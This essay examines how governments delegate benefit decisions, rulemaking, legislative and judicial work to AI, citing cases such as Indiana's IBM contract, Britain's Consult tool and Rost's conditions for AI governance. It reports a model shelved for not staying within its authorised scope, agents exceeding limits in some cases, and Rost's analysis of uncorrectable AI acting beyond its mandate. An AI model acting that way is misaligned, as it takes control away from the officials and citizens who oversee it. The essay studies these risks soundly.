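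In Indiana the failure came at intake. In 2006 the state signed a ten-year contract worth more than $1 billion with IBM to modernise applications for food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Instead of dealing with a caseworker who knew their file, applicants now entered their data online or by phone, faxed in their documents and spoke to whoever answered at a call centre. The staff there were too inexperienced to handle complicated calls and couldn't index the millions of pages that came in. Denials rose by 50%. Many had nothing to do with eligibility, because the system treated a lost document as a refusal to cooperate.

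Virginia Eubanks reports in *Automating Inequality* that the error rate for food aid rose from 5.9% in 2006 to 19.4% in 2008. About 1,500 state employees had moved to a contractor. Those who stayed with the state had to correct the mistakes, and many burned out and left. Indiana cancelled the contract in 2009 and went back to local offices and caseworkers for much of the work. It could do so after three years because experienced people were still around. After ten years, it might have had to train new ones.

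### Agents that act in government systems

Most of these systems did one task with one set of data. An AI agent can read a file, request a document, enter a result and send the letter, so it could carry a case through all five steps. There are few public examples of agents deciding cases in 2026. According to PYMNTS, appointment management, checking documents and giving information lead the World Economic Forum's ranking of functions for agents, and most of that work belongs to intake.

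Citizens have gone further than officials in using AI on individual cases. Amy Gleason, who heads the US DOGE Service, a federal technology unit, spent months trying to recover taxes that the District of Columbia had withheld by mistake. She then gave the job to an AI agent, which found that the city was waiting for a utility bill to prove where she lived, obtained the bill, uploaded it and phoned the city to follow up. When she told the story at an event in November 2026, she couldn't yet say whether the refund would arrive, MeriTalk reports. At the two federal health agencies where she also works, staff can use AI to compare documents but have no agents.

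How much an agent can do alone depends on how reliable it has to be. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. In November 2025 it estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, and an 80% chance of completing tasks that would take 27 minutes.

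Newer models can do much longer tasks. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of 16 hours or more with a 50% success rate. An office that wants 99% success would have to assign it much shorter tasks. If the risk of failure were the same in every minute, a model that completes 16-hour tasks half the time would reach 80% on tasks of about five hours and 99% only on tasks under 14 minutes. Under the same assumption, Claude Opus 4.5 would have reached 80% on tasks of about an hour and a half, more than three times the length METR measured, so the true limit at 99% may be even shorter than 14 minutes.

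METR's figures come from software tasks, which are less repetitive than benefit claims, so they are only a rough guide here. An office can also reduce errors by checking results along the way. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 97% of the time gets 74% of cases entirely right. If a check after each step catches nine mistakes in ten and the office corrects them, the share rises to 97%. Such checks are easy for bound steps, such as confirming that a payslip carries the claimant's name or that an award matches the official table. No similar check can tell whether a witness was telling the truth, which is another reason to let agents handle bound decisions first.

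An agent can also complete its task by doing something it had no permission to do. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. If a government office uses an agent to handle a million cases, and the agent stays within its limits in 99.9% of them, it still exceeds them in 1,000.

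Gleason pointed out that an agent with a person's login can do everything that person can, even if she wants it to do only a few things. This also applies to an agent that uses a caseworker's account. An office can instead give the agent its own account, with permission to read the income register, ask for a missing payslip and approve a claim up to a fixed amount. If that account can't change bank details, refuse a claim or issue a debt, the agent can't do those things even if it ignores its instructions.

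## Letting AI write regulations

An agent with narrow permissions still applies rules that somebody wrote. Many of these are regulations, which ministries and agencies make under powers granted by the legislature. An AI that drafts regulations therefore influences every later case under them, including cases that other software decides.

### The steps of making a rule

Suppose a ministry wants to protect workers who cut stone worktops from silica dust, which can cause fatal lung disease. It chooses this problem over others and gathers evidence. It then sets out options, such as a legal limit on dust, compulsory water-cooled saws or a ban on the worst materials. Next it drafts a rule, asks the public for comments and answers them. The minister adopts the rule, and some years later officials review whether it still makes sense.

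| Step | Work that governments have given AI, or plan to | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | No clear example | Ministers and agency heads choose |
| Gathering evidence | Summarising long documents (Redbox, Britain) | The official who asked |
| Framing options | Drafting briefing notes (Redbox) | The official, then the minister |
| Drafting | Writing the text that supports a rule (US Transportation Department) | Agency lawyers, later the courts |
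| Consulting | Sorting responses by theme (Consult, Britain) | Officials approve the themes and check some of the sorting |
| Answering comments | No clear example beyond the same sorting | Officials write the answers |
| Adopting | No clear example | A minister or agency head signs |
| Reviewing | Searching old rules for ones to cut (Virginia) | Agencies make any change themselves |

The AI assistant Redbox helped 5,330 officials at its peak, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. The government has stopped developing it because commercial assistants now do much the same work. AI has gone furthest in consulting on new rules and reviewing old ones, where officials face more text than they can read. Sorting that text affects which objections and old rules get an official's attention, even though it looks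 like clerical work.

### Sorting 50,000 responses

In 2025 the Independent Water Commission, which examined how England and Wales regulate their water companies, received more than 50,000 responses to its call for evidence. The UK government says its AI tool Consult sorted them into themes in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.

Consult uses a language model to propose themes for each question. Officials edit and approve the list, then the model assigns each answer one or more themes, and a dashboard shows how often each theme appears. DSIT's *Consult*, the technology department's public record of the tool, states that the tool makes no decisions.

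The Independent Water Commission (2025) counted 50,114 responses, of which 48,345 (96%) came through four campaigns. It dealt separately with two of these campaigns, whose 4,146 responses didn't follow its questionnaire. Its policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and environmental groups. This was a sensible use of their time, but it meant that software analysed the responses from most members of the public.

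The 22 hours can't have covered much of the sorting. Reviewers in a later test of Consult took a median of 19 seconds per answer, and at that speed they would check about 4,200 answers in 22 hours.

The UK government also says that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. But matching either of two groups is easier than matching one. If both figures are right, Consult's average agreement with a single group must be between about 61% and 69%. This is consistent with a report by the Incubator for AI, the government team that built the tool, that reviewers changed nothing for 64–69% of responses. Consult's agreement with a single group was still higher than the groups' agreement with each other, but by much less than the 83% figure suggests.

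A larger test has a different weakness, because its reviewers saw the AI's themes before making their own judgments. In Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed the themes Consult had assigned to 87,738 answers from a consultation on disability benefits. A single reviewer left the themes unchanged for 73% of answers, while two reviewers gave identical themes for only 65%. The Incubator concludes that the tool is at least as good as a human process. But two people who edit copies of the same draft usually end up closer to the draft than to each other, whoever wrote it. The reviewers added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, which suggests that Consult misses points more often than it invents them.

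In an earlier test, two policy advisers labelled answers themselves and a senior adviser decided which labels were right. According to DSIT, the AI matched the senior adviser on 62% of themes and the two advisers on 70–73%. That test covered only 200 responses to each of three questions, and it used an early version of Consult, which may have improved since. Another test in which reviewers don't see the tool's answers would show whether it has.

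All these figures come from the government, and TechRadar's *Humphrey to the rescue* notes that Consult has no independent benchmark scores. The closest independent evidence concerns other models. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) had four models analyse 1,260 comments on an American rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food aid. The models correctly told support from opposition about 93–96% of the time, but they organised the arguments quite differently, averaging from 137 to 237 themes depending on the model. The deepest disagreements disappeared when the researchers supplied 17 fixed categories written by experts, but the researchers think the categories suppressed these disagreements without resolving them.

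Consult's approved list of themes may hide disagreement in the same way. In the benefits consultation, reviewers marked 4.5% of answers, or about 3,200, as raising something the list didn't cover. The Incubator for AI takes this as reassurance that the list missed no common theme. But a consultation is meant to find mistakes as well as count opinions, and only one person may have noticed a given mistake. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark built from American rulemaking, finds that comments are often expert and address particular provisions, contrary to the belief that worthless ones swamp the process.

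An objection that few people raise can also decide whether a court enforces a rule. In 1977 an American appeals court refused to enforce a food safety rule against a producer of smoked whitefish, partly because the agency had never answered the objection that the required heating would ruin the product. Software that sorts comments by theme might correctly file that objection under "cost to business", but an official who saw only the theme would not know that the rule could end the smoked whitefish trade.

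The UK government said in May 2025 that it would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials reviewing each response, though they would always review the themes and how the tool sorted responses into them. English courts expect decision-makers to consider consultation responses conscientiously, and DSIT acknowledges unresolved legal concerns about ensuring that all responses are properly read. The government has used Consult on 38 live consultations in 10 departments and plans to offer it to all central departments from 2027, subject to further testing.

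Running a second model and having people check the answers on which the two differ would improve the process with little extra work. Najera and colleagues propose something similar. If the models differed on a fifth of 50,000 answers, checking those at 19 seconds each would take about 53 hours. Publishing the responses would also let outsiders look for objections that both models missed.

### Finding old rules to cut

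Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, launched a pilot AI review of the state's regulations in July 2025, according to *Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order 51* (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2025). The startup Vulcan Technologies led the work. According to the magazine *Reason*, the order directed agencies to use AI to check whether their regulations have a basis in statute, duplicate or contradict other laws, resemble those of neighbouring states, and could be shorter.

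PYMNTS credits the AI with uncovering more than $1.4 billion in annual savings. But the Virginia Office of Regulatory Management, in its report at the end of Youngkin's term, attributes that sum to its whole effort over almost four years and says AI sped it up. Officials had already gone through the regulations line by line before the AI review, and Route Fifty's *Inside Virginia’s AI-driven streamlining of regulations* (2025) reports that they had cut 26.8% of requirements by then. The Office's final report gives a reduction of 35% of regulations. If the two figures measure the same thing, at most about 8 of the 35 points came after the AI review began. Some of those later cuts would probably have happened without AI, because a governor about to leave office has reasons to hurry.

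Youngkin's successor set her own procedures for new and amended rules in *Development and Review of State Agency Regulations* (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2026). A governor can easily end a pilot that rests on a predecessor's order, so this kind of delegation is unusually reversible.

The federal plan was much larger. In September 2025, Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* described an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" with which DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency once led by Elon Musk, intended to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. An AI cannot eliminate rules just by listing them, because American law treats repealing a rule as rulemaking, so an agency must normally publish its proposal, take comments and give reasons. If each of 100,000 repeals took only ten hours of officials' time, the work would occupy about 600 officials for a year.

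Courts enforce this duty. In 1983 the Supreme Court set aside the Transportation Department's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because the department had not explained why it didn't simply require airbags.

Mistakes in repealing rules are also harder to notice than mistakes in keeping them. A firm will complain about a pointless rule, but the people a repealed rule protected may never have known it existed. None of the four checks in Virginia's order covers the harm a rule prevents. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who wrote the essay on DOGE's tool, think AI suits the neutral work of removing outdated or duplicate provisions, which Ireland has had people do. They do not expect neutrality from the American projects, whose sponsors openly want less regulation.

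### The agency's own reasons

The Transportation Department has also planned to use Google's Gemini to speed up deregulation, including by drafting supporting text for rulemaking, according to ProPublica reporting cited in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

That text carries great legal weight. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) outlines the usual American procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and must consider them before issuing the final rule. The agency must also answer significant objections and, in court, defend the rule with the reasons it gave at the time. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a plan to add a citizenship question to the census because the government's stated reason appeared contrived.

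Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Stokel-Walker that he was shocked by how casually officials acknowledged using AI. He warned that a judge can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency skips required procedures.

Defenders of the plan could answer that staff have always written these explanations for agency heads to sign. Since a 1941 ruling, American courts have generally refused to examine how an agency head reached a decision, so a text would probably not be unlawful just because Gemini drafted it. The danger is that an official who has decided to repeal a rule asks for a justification and within seconds gets a fluent one unrelated to her actual reasons. Human lawyers can also invent reasons afterwards, but they know when they are doing it and may refuse. An agency could reduce this danger by having officials write down their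 reasons before the AI drafts anything, and by having a lawyer compare the draft with them.

Caputo's 2025 paper cites *Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017) among works on whether agencies' use of AI satisfies the legal limits on delegation and the guarantees of fair procedure and equal protection. Caputo suggests that people give the AI a stated purpose and consider keeping some decisions for themselves, just as Congress must be explicit when it lets an agency decide a question of major importance. An AI that makes governance decisions should also have to consider and address public comments.

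The purpose has to be specific enough to settle the main choice, which here is how much protection workers should get. If a ministry tells an AI to "make stone cutting safer", it leaves the AI to decide how much a worker's health is worth. The ministry makes that decision itself when it asks for the cheapest rule that keeps new cases of lung disease below one in 1,000 workers a year.

### Value choices that look technical

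In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) distinguishes routine decisions on individual cases, technical rules that rest on scientific evidence, and trade-offs between values on which reasonable people disagree. He expects AI to help most with routine cases. For technical rules, it can make the evidence easier to process and understand. When values conflict, he thinks AI should explain the choice and leave it to democratic institutions. Otherwise it risks "values laundering", or hiding a moral or political choice behind an appearance of neutral calculation.

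These categories overlap within a single rule. Suppose a limit on silica dust would cost employers £100 million now and prevent 30 deaths about 20 years from now, and the ministry values each prevented death at £5 million. Economists usually discount future benefits, valuing them less the further away they are. At a discount rate of 3.5% a year, the prevented deaths are worth £75 million today, less than the rule costs, but at 1.5% they are worth £111 million and the rule passes. The evidence about dust is the same in both cases, so the result depends on how much the ministry cares about people 20 years from now.

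An AI asked for a recommendation would have to choose a rate or copy one from earlier documents, and a busy minister might read only the conclusion. Caputo instead wants AI to state which assumptions a result depends on and how the result changes under others. Here, it would show the minister both figures. Human experts also bury such choices, and he acknowledges that critics have accused scientific advisers of much the same thing. AI could therefore make rulemaking more honest than it is now, if the agency asks it to state its assumptions.

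Caputo would also require agencies to publish a "Model and System Dossier" for any AI they rely on to make rules or decide cases. It would record what the system does, where its data came from, how well it performs, and whether the people reviewing its output actually use their discretion. Courts would then defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly. This approach would work best for decisions with known right answers, and there are none for how to frame options. All four models in the study by Najera and colleagues would do well in an audit of whether they could tell support from opposition, but they would give officials different pictures of the same comments.

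### Whether rules should come after individual cases

People who rank government functions by risk usually suggest delegating individual cases to AI before rule-writing, because a mistake in a rule affects everyone the rule covers. This argument is weaker when software decides the cases, because software also repeats its mistakes from case to case. The averaging formula in Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, worked like a regulation that nobody had published, consulted on or defended.

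The opposite argument is that these protections make a bad rule easier to find and fix than wrong decisions in individual cases. A ministry normally publishes a draft rule, anyone can object, a court can strike the rule down for everyone, and the ministry can repeal it. A wrong refusal is recorded only in one person's file. If a benefit rule wrongly excludes 1% of 500,000 claimants, all 5,000 errors come from a sentence that any lawyer can read. If an AI wrongly refuses the same number for scattered reasons, somebody has to find the mistakes one by one.

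But publishing a draft mainly protects the people who read it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* cites research showing that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, and Caputo notes that ordinary people often don't know a proposed rule exists. Suppose one mistake costs 20 firms £1 million each and another costs 400,000 people £50 each. Both cost £20 million in total, but each firm would pay a lawyer to object, while few people would give up an afternoon to save £50.

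Slow rulemaking protects people from bad rules before they take effect, but prolongs the harm afterwards. According to Caputo, the latest American revision of the limit on fine particles in the air took three years to change one number, drew 700,000 comments and needed a 200-page explanation. Correcting a bad rule can take just as long. The invented safety rules in the earlier example tolerated only a 9% chance that the AI was bad because people would be slow to detect mistakes in them. If agencies use AI to make rules much faster, outsiders will have less time to find mistakes before the rules take effect.

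The case for delegating rulemaking early therefore applies to the steps whose results outsiders can check: drafting the text, gathering evidence if the agency publishes its sources, and sorting comments if it publishes them all. An agency could reasonably let AI draft rules before letting it refuse contested benefit claims.

A single mistake in adopting or repealing a rule affects everyone the rule covers, so the usual argument for waiting to delegate fully applies to those steps. It has little bearing on choosing the problem or framing the options. Outsiders can criticize the option in the draft, but they may never learn that the AI dropped a better one, so officials should write their own list of options before they see the AI's.

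Agencies should delegate drafting to AI before they delegate answering public comments, because publishing a draft rule protects against mistakes only if somebody understands the objections. If the same model writes the rule and summarises the comments, it may overlook an objection to a mistake for the same reason that it made the mistake.

Caputo would extend some of rulemaking's protections to individual decisions. Under his "material-model-change trigger", an agency whose software update effectively amends a rule would have to follow the procedure for changing rules. Suppose a new version starts counting regular gifts from relatives as income, and this changes the result for 30,000 of a million claims. The agency might have to publish the update and take comments first. It couldn't do that for every small correction, so it would need a threshold. It could set one by running each new version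 on the previous year's cases and counting how many results change.

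## Legislatures, courts, the use of force and other constitutional functions

Courts can strike down a bad regulation, legislatures can take back the power to make it, and voters can remove the government that adopted it. These corrections all come from constitutional functions, so an AI that performs one of those functions badly may make mistakes elsewhere in government harder to correct.

Six constitutional functions matter most for delegation. Each combines work that software could do and people could check with work that needs judgement.

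| Function | A part with a checkable result | A part that needs judgement | Who can correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making statutes | Finding wrong cross-references in a bill | Deciding who pays for a new benefit | A later parliament, or a constitutional court |
| Judging | Working out whether an appeal arrived in time | Deciding which witness to believe | A higher court |
| Running elections | Counting paper ballots | Deciding whether irregularities void the result | A court, if it acts quickly |
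| Using emergency powers | Measuring how fast a river is rising | Deciding when the emergency is over | Parliament and the courts, if they can still meet |
| Commanding police and armed forces | Keeping track of vehicles and fuel | Deciding whether to shoot | Nobody, once someone is dead |
| Changing the terms of the delegation | Listing which systems hold which permissions | Deciding whether AI should get more authority | Whoever still has the power to take it back |

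Even routine work can do irreversible harm. Suppose software removes people who have died or moved away from a register of 5 million voters, and wrongly removes 0.5% of the register, or 25,000 people. Many of them will find out at the polling station, and restoring their names the next day will be too late for them to vote in that election.

Writers on delegation usually put constitutional functions last because the harm can be irreversible and because many of these decisions have no right answer against which an office could test an AI. Who has the authority to make them therefore matters more. Well before governments considered AI for such work, economists studied a version of this problem, which was what decisions a democracy should leave to officials whom voters can't remove.

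### Which decisions suit unelected experts

*The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) compares public decisions made by referendum, by a "politician" who must seek re-election, and by a "judge" who cannot be voted out. Most of its analysis of judges also applies to appointed officials with secure jobs.

In their model, officials know which option is best for the public but may not want it. They want to leave a legacy and stay in office. Suppose a country makes two decisions in a row, and 80% of officials share the public's interests, while the rest would choose the wrong option each time. The option that voters favour is right 60% of the time on a technical question and 90% of the time on a familiar one, such as a question about basic values. The table shows how many of the two decisions would be right on average.

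| Who decides | Technical question | Familiar question |
|---|---|---|
| The public | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| A judge | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| A politician who mainly wants re-election | 1.40 | 1.70 |
| A politician who mainly wants a legacy | 1.63 | 1.73 |

A politician who wants re-election makes the popular choice first and follows her own view only once her seat is safe, while one who wants a legacy follows her own view from the start. Voters replace the second politician if she makes the unpopular choice, and this removes a larger share of the officials who don't share voters' interests than of those who do. Maskin and Tirole conclude that politicians are better than judges for the weightiest decisions, where the wish for a legacy is likely to be strongest, though a referendum may be better still.

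They favour judges for highly technical decisions, because finding the right answer takes effort and a politician who will make the popular choice anyway has little reason to look for it. They also favour judges where a majority is very likely to oppress a minority, and interpret the US Constitution as moving control from elected to appointed officials when minority rights are in danger.

The judge in this model is useful because nobody can remove her for an unpopular decision. Like her, an AI doesn't run for office, but if a government can retrain or replace it overnight, it has neither a judge's independence nor a politician's need to answer to voters. Using one AI in every court would also carry the same risk as using one system in every benefits office, because a single fault would affect them all.

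Alesina and Tabellini (2007), in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, also favour unelected officials for technical work, but for a different reason. In their model, results depend on ability, effort and luck. Senior officials work hard to look able to potential employers, while politicians work hard enough to win the next election. When ability varies widely, a good result is strong evidence of talent, so officials have more reason to try, while politicians have less because their effort is less likely to decide the election.

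Suppose luck has a variance of 1 and effort becomes steadily more tiring. If ability has a variance of 0.25, the official's effort is 0.20 and the politician's is 0.36. If ability has a variance of 4, the official's effort is 0.80 and the politician's is 0.18.

Neither career prospects nor the risk of losing a seat works as an incentive for software. The company that supplies the AI has a reputation to protect, but only among people who can tell good results from bad. The argument for giving technical tasks to experts therefore extends to AI only where somebody can measure the outcome, as voters and legislators can when a central bank has an inflation target.

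Many people would also say that politicians should decide who gains and who loses. The 2003 draft of Alesina and Tabellini's *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* leaned towards politicians where a policy sets large groups of voters against each other. The published version is less definite. People who didn't know which group they would belong to would generally prefer an unelected official, provided somebody could instruct her to be fair. Politicians keep such decisions anyway because they can use them to win support.

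An AI would follow an instruction to be fair more consistently than most officials, but somebody has to define fairness. Suppose a government has £100 million to divide between two regions with equal populations, and three-quarters of the country's poor live in one of them. Dividing the money by population would give the poorer region £50 million, while dividing it by number of poor people would give it £75 million. Once a parliament has chosen the rule, dividing the money is a bound decision, but the rule itself should be chosen by people whom voters can remove.

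### Officials who can refuse

Governments need thousands of people to carry out their orders, which checks their power less formally than elections and courts do. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, describe the number and continuity of American civil servants as ballast that resists change. The law always leaves some room for judgement, and a human civil service spreads that judgement among many people, most of whom outlast any president. If AI replaced them, a president could change one instruction to redirect a welfare programme to favour one group, or to steer immigration officers toward another.

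*Liberty by Design*, an online book written by a programmer in 2025, applies the argument to unlawful orders. It notes that employees may refuse to do something unethical or may tell the public about it, and that most soldiers would not fire on civilians even if ordered to. A commander with fully automated forces would not have to worry about refusal or disclosure.

Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of 200 officials, each with a 2% chance of refusing or reporting it. If they decide independently, there is a 98% chance that at least one will do so. If software takes over most of the work and only ten officials remain, the chance falls to 18%.

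Real officials watch what their colleagues do, so the first figure is too high. A single refusal may also change nothing. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the army removed him and went ahead. Australian officials carried out the Robodebt scheme for years. Refusal is an unreliable check, but a government that replaced its staff with AI would lose it.

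Civil servants can also resist lawful orders, and voters who elect a new government expect it to change things. Schneier and Sanders accept that AI could help new leaders carry out the electorate's wishes quickly. A better reform would make lawful change easier while keeping unlawful change hard, but staff who delay orders do not reliably distinguish lawful ones from unlawful ones.

Developers could train an AI to refuse unlawful orders. It might do so more reliably than people, and in every office at once. But lawyers often disagree about what is lawful, and whoever can change the AI's instructions may be able to stop it from refusing. Schneier and Sanders add that the few companies behind the most widely used models work largely in secret, can be pressured by politicians, and want their favour.

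A government could instead require every change to the instructions to go to the auditors and the legislature two weeks before it took effect. An unlawful change would again have to get past people who could object. Emergencies would need an exception, with a deadline for reporting the change afterwards.

### AI for the people who oversee government

If ministries automate and the bodies that oversee them don't, power shifts toward the ministries. *Liberty by Design* therefore recommends giving legislatures and courts AI to expand their oversight, while keeping people in charge. The argument rests on plausible scenarios rather than evidence from any country. Still, it suggests that parliaments, auditors and courts may need AI early as support, even if they are the last to give it any authority.

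Suppose a ministry's software decides 5 million cases a year, and the audit office has 20 people who can each read 1,600 files. A random sample of the 32,000 files they can read, or 0.64% of the total, is enough to estimate how often the ministry gets cases wrong, because the accuracy of the estimate depends mainly on the size of the sample. The sample is much less useful for finding rare faults. If the software wrongly refuses 400 people because of the way their town writes addresses, the sample would contain only two or three of them, and the auditors would probably miss the pattern. An AI that searched all 5 million files for unusual clusters of refusals could find it, and auditors could then read the files it flagged.

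Auditors who use AI may also come to approve whatever the software doesn't flag, as officials do when they stop judging the advice they get. An audit tool built on the ministry's own model may miss the same problems as that model. A parliament could buy its tool from a different supplier, keep auditing a random sample alongside the AI search, and pay for both from its own budget so that the ministry can't cut the funding.

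The auditors would also need access to the ministry's files and to the instructions its software follows. A parliament would have to grant that access by law, and it has more leverage to demand it before the ministry automates than afterwards.

### AI in parliaments

Parliaments already use AI, mostly to process text. According to Stokel-Walker, the Italian Senate uses it to group similar amendments, spot overlaps and flag possible filibusters, so that staff can compare the substance of amendments faster than by hand. Italy's Chamber of Deputies has backed a project that summarises committee amendments and checks bills against drafting standards.

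Legislatures can need help handling large numbers of amendments. In 2015 an Italian senator, Roberto Calderoli, used software to produce about 82 million amendments to one constitutional reform. Reading them aloud without a break, at one second each, would have taken more than two and a half years.

But grouping amendments can affect the result. Under a practice called the kangaroo, the Italian Senate can vote on one amendment and skip others that are substantially the same. If the software wrongly groups an amendment that protects a small industry with twenty that only delay the bill, the Senate may never vote on it. Obstruction is also one of the few tools a parliamentary minority has, so labelling an amendment as a filibuster is a political judgement. A simple safeguard would be to let the senators who wrote the amendments see the groupings before the vote, because they know best what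 each one was for.

Brazil's Chamber of Deputies is expanding Ulysses, a programme that analyses and classifies legislative material. It is introducing an internal chatbot and making it easier for staff to use commercial models. New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office, which drafts the country's laws, has only tested AI, using it to write first drafts of the notes that explain each clause of a bill. The office was concerned about control over its data and about relying too heavily on AI.

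Explanatory notes are a good task to delegate to AI first, because a drafter who knows the clause can quickly see whether the note describes it correctly. Mistakes she misses could still matter, since courts in some countries consult these notes when a law is unclear.

In Estonia, a member of the public used AI to build a tool that checks bills for mistakes. It found a flaw that let online casinos avoid tax, which was costing the state about €2 million a month. Prime Minister Kristen Michal then encouraged parliament to consider using AI to check bills. Checking bills for mistakes is one of the safest uses of AI in lawmaking, because a lawyer can confirm each mistake by reading the text, and a false alarm wastes only the lawyer's time. If a false alarm takes an hour of work at £50 and a missed loophole costs £1 million, the tool is worth using even if it finds only one real loophole in 10,000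 alarms. A clean result is less useful, because the tool may have missed something.

All these uses belong in the advisory column of the grid. Albania gave an AI system the title of minister in 2025, but the prime minister remained responsible for it.

### AI in courts

Courts use AI in a similar way. British immigration judges may use Copilot to organise a case but not to analyse evidence. The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they help judges interpret facts or apply the law. Lawmakers wrote in its preamble that people must make the final decision.

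The case of Eric Loomis, whose judge had seen his score from the program COMPAS, shows how hard it can be for a court to supervise even simple software. Rost (2026) points out in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that the Wisconsin Supreme Court required warnings to judges about the program's limitations, but the program's workings stayed hidden because the developer called them a trade secret. Later research found that COMPAS's predictions of reoffending were no better than those of untrained volunteers who had very little information. The warnings may make judges more careful, but they don't help them find out which scores are wrong.

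Language models can do something closer to judging. In 2025 Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case, which other researchers had already given to 31 American federal judges. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. The judges' decisions depended on sympathy, but GPT-4o followed precedent, as law students had. Posner and Saran tried and failed to prompt it into deciding more like the judges.

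This result can count for or against the AI. Sympathy for a defendant should not affect whether a lower court applied the law correctly, so the AI arguably did the job better. But judges also have to notice when a rule leads to an outcome its makers would not have wanted, and a judge who never departs from precedent will miss those cases. The experiment tested an older model on a single invented case, so it can't show how AI would handle disputed facts, which take up much of lower courts' work.

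Courts make both bound and discretionary decisions, as other offices do, but less of their work is bound. Checking a filing date or calculating interest on a debt has a right answer. Uncontested small claims may come close, provided the person sued received the papers. Sentencing, custody disputes and cases that depend on a witness's honesty need judgement.

When judges in different towns disagree, a higher court can see where the law is unclear. If one AI model decided every case, that disagreement would disappear whether or not the model was right, and the higher court might not notice that there was a legal question to settle.

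### What the public accepts

People view AI more favourably in welfare-to-work programmes and refugee settlement than in parole decisions, according to research cited in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025).

In their own survey, 589 Americans each rated the acceptability of 12 out of 100 uses of AI, which included determining criminal sentences. About 70 people rated each use. The average ratings ranged from highly unacceptable to fully acceptable, and five perceived qualities predicted them very accurately: risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability.

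Risk and benefit correspond roughly to the cautious rule and the value rule. Reduced accountability is separate, and suggests that people may reject an AI judge that makes few mistakes if nobody has to answer for them. A government that wants public support for AI in courts might therefore gain more by naming the human judge responsible than by publishing a lower error rate, though the survey didn't test this directly.

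Acceptance can also change. People with more personal experience of AI found its uses more acceptable, perhaps because experience reassures them or because people who like AI use it more. Either way, acceptance does not show that the AI does the work well. Trust in governments is another problem. Stokel-Walker cites an August 2025 survey in which only 29% of Britons trusted their government to use AI accurately and fairly.

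### Rost's six conditions

Rost imagines an AI that is more capable than every person and institution in most areas of government but has authority only over a defined task, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Governments keep all their other powers, people can suspend or end the AI's role, and its mandate needs regular renewal. He also assumes that the AI tries to do its job, so the problems he finds don't depend on it having hostile aims.

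He first applies his six conditions to existing institutions, and then to this system.

| Condition | Existing institution | Verdict on a far more capable AI | Possible solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Risk scores in criminal sentencing | Fails, because citizens can't assess reasons they can't follow | New political theory |
| Accountability | Independent central banks | Fails for now, because overseers can't judge its work | Technical progress |
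| Corrigibility | Roman dictators and emergency powers | Fails for now, because nobody knows how to guarantee it | Technical progress |
| Non-domination | The European Commission | Fails, because people can't control an agent that outperforms them | New political theory |
| Subsidiarity | EU rules that let national parliaments object | Fails, because success keeps widening its task | Better institutions |
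| Institutional resilience | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, because everything depends on one system | Better institutions |

He considers four of the six failures structural, meaning that they come from the gap in ability and would remain no matter how people built the system. The exceptions are accountability and corrigibility.

If a central bank explains its decisions badly, legislators can still question its governor, and the government can appoint someone else. A weakness in one check leaves the others working. When an AI is far more capable than its overseers, every check depends on whether they can judge its work. If they can't, all the checks fail together, much as two AI systems built on the same model can miss the same mistakes.

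The limits on the AI's task would also come under pressure. A legislature that sees the AI do well may lawfully give it more to do. In a crisis, the AI may act beyond its mandate, and the legislature may approve afterwards because the action worked. The boundaries between policy areas are also vague.

Rost compares this with the Roman Republic, where the Senate could have a dictator appointed for at most six months in an emergency. Cincinnatus is said to have resigned after sixteen days in 458 BC. The arrangement depended on other Romans being able to judge and punish the dictator. Modern emergency powers have often outlasted their emergencies because the mechanisms for ending them are weaker than those for granting them.

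Formal objections may not help much either. In 2012 twelve national parliaments objected to an EU proposal on the right to strike, enough to force the European Commission to review it. The Commission withdrew the proposal but said it did so because member governments didn't support it. It could have kept the proposal despite the objections.

Critics can say that Rost's result is true by definition. He requires that people understand and control whoever governs them, and then considers an AI that they can't understand or control. He replies that his conditions give varied results for existing institutions, which a rigged test would not. That answers only part of the objection, since his conclusions about legitimacy and non-domination do follow almost directly from how he describes the system. His explanation of why separate checks fail together is more informative, and it doesn't depend on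 the AI being superintelligent. Oversight could weaken in the same way wherever software improves faster than the tools for examining it.

His results also depend on details that might change. He distinguishes reasoning that is hidden from reasoning that no human could follow even if she saw all of it. If the AI's reasoning is only hidden, better tools could reveal it, and legitimacy would become a technical problem. Having several AIs check one another could make a failure less damaging. He treats failing any one of the six conditions as disqualifying, although he concedes that existing institutions don't fully meet them all.

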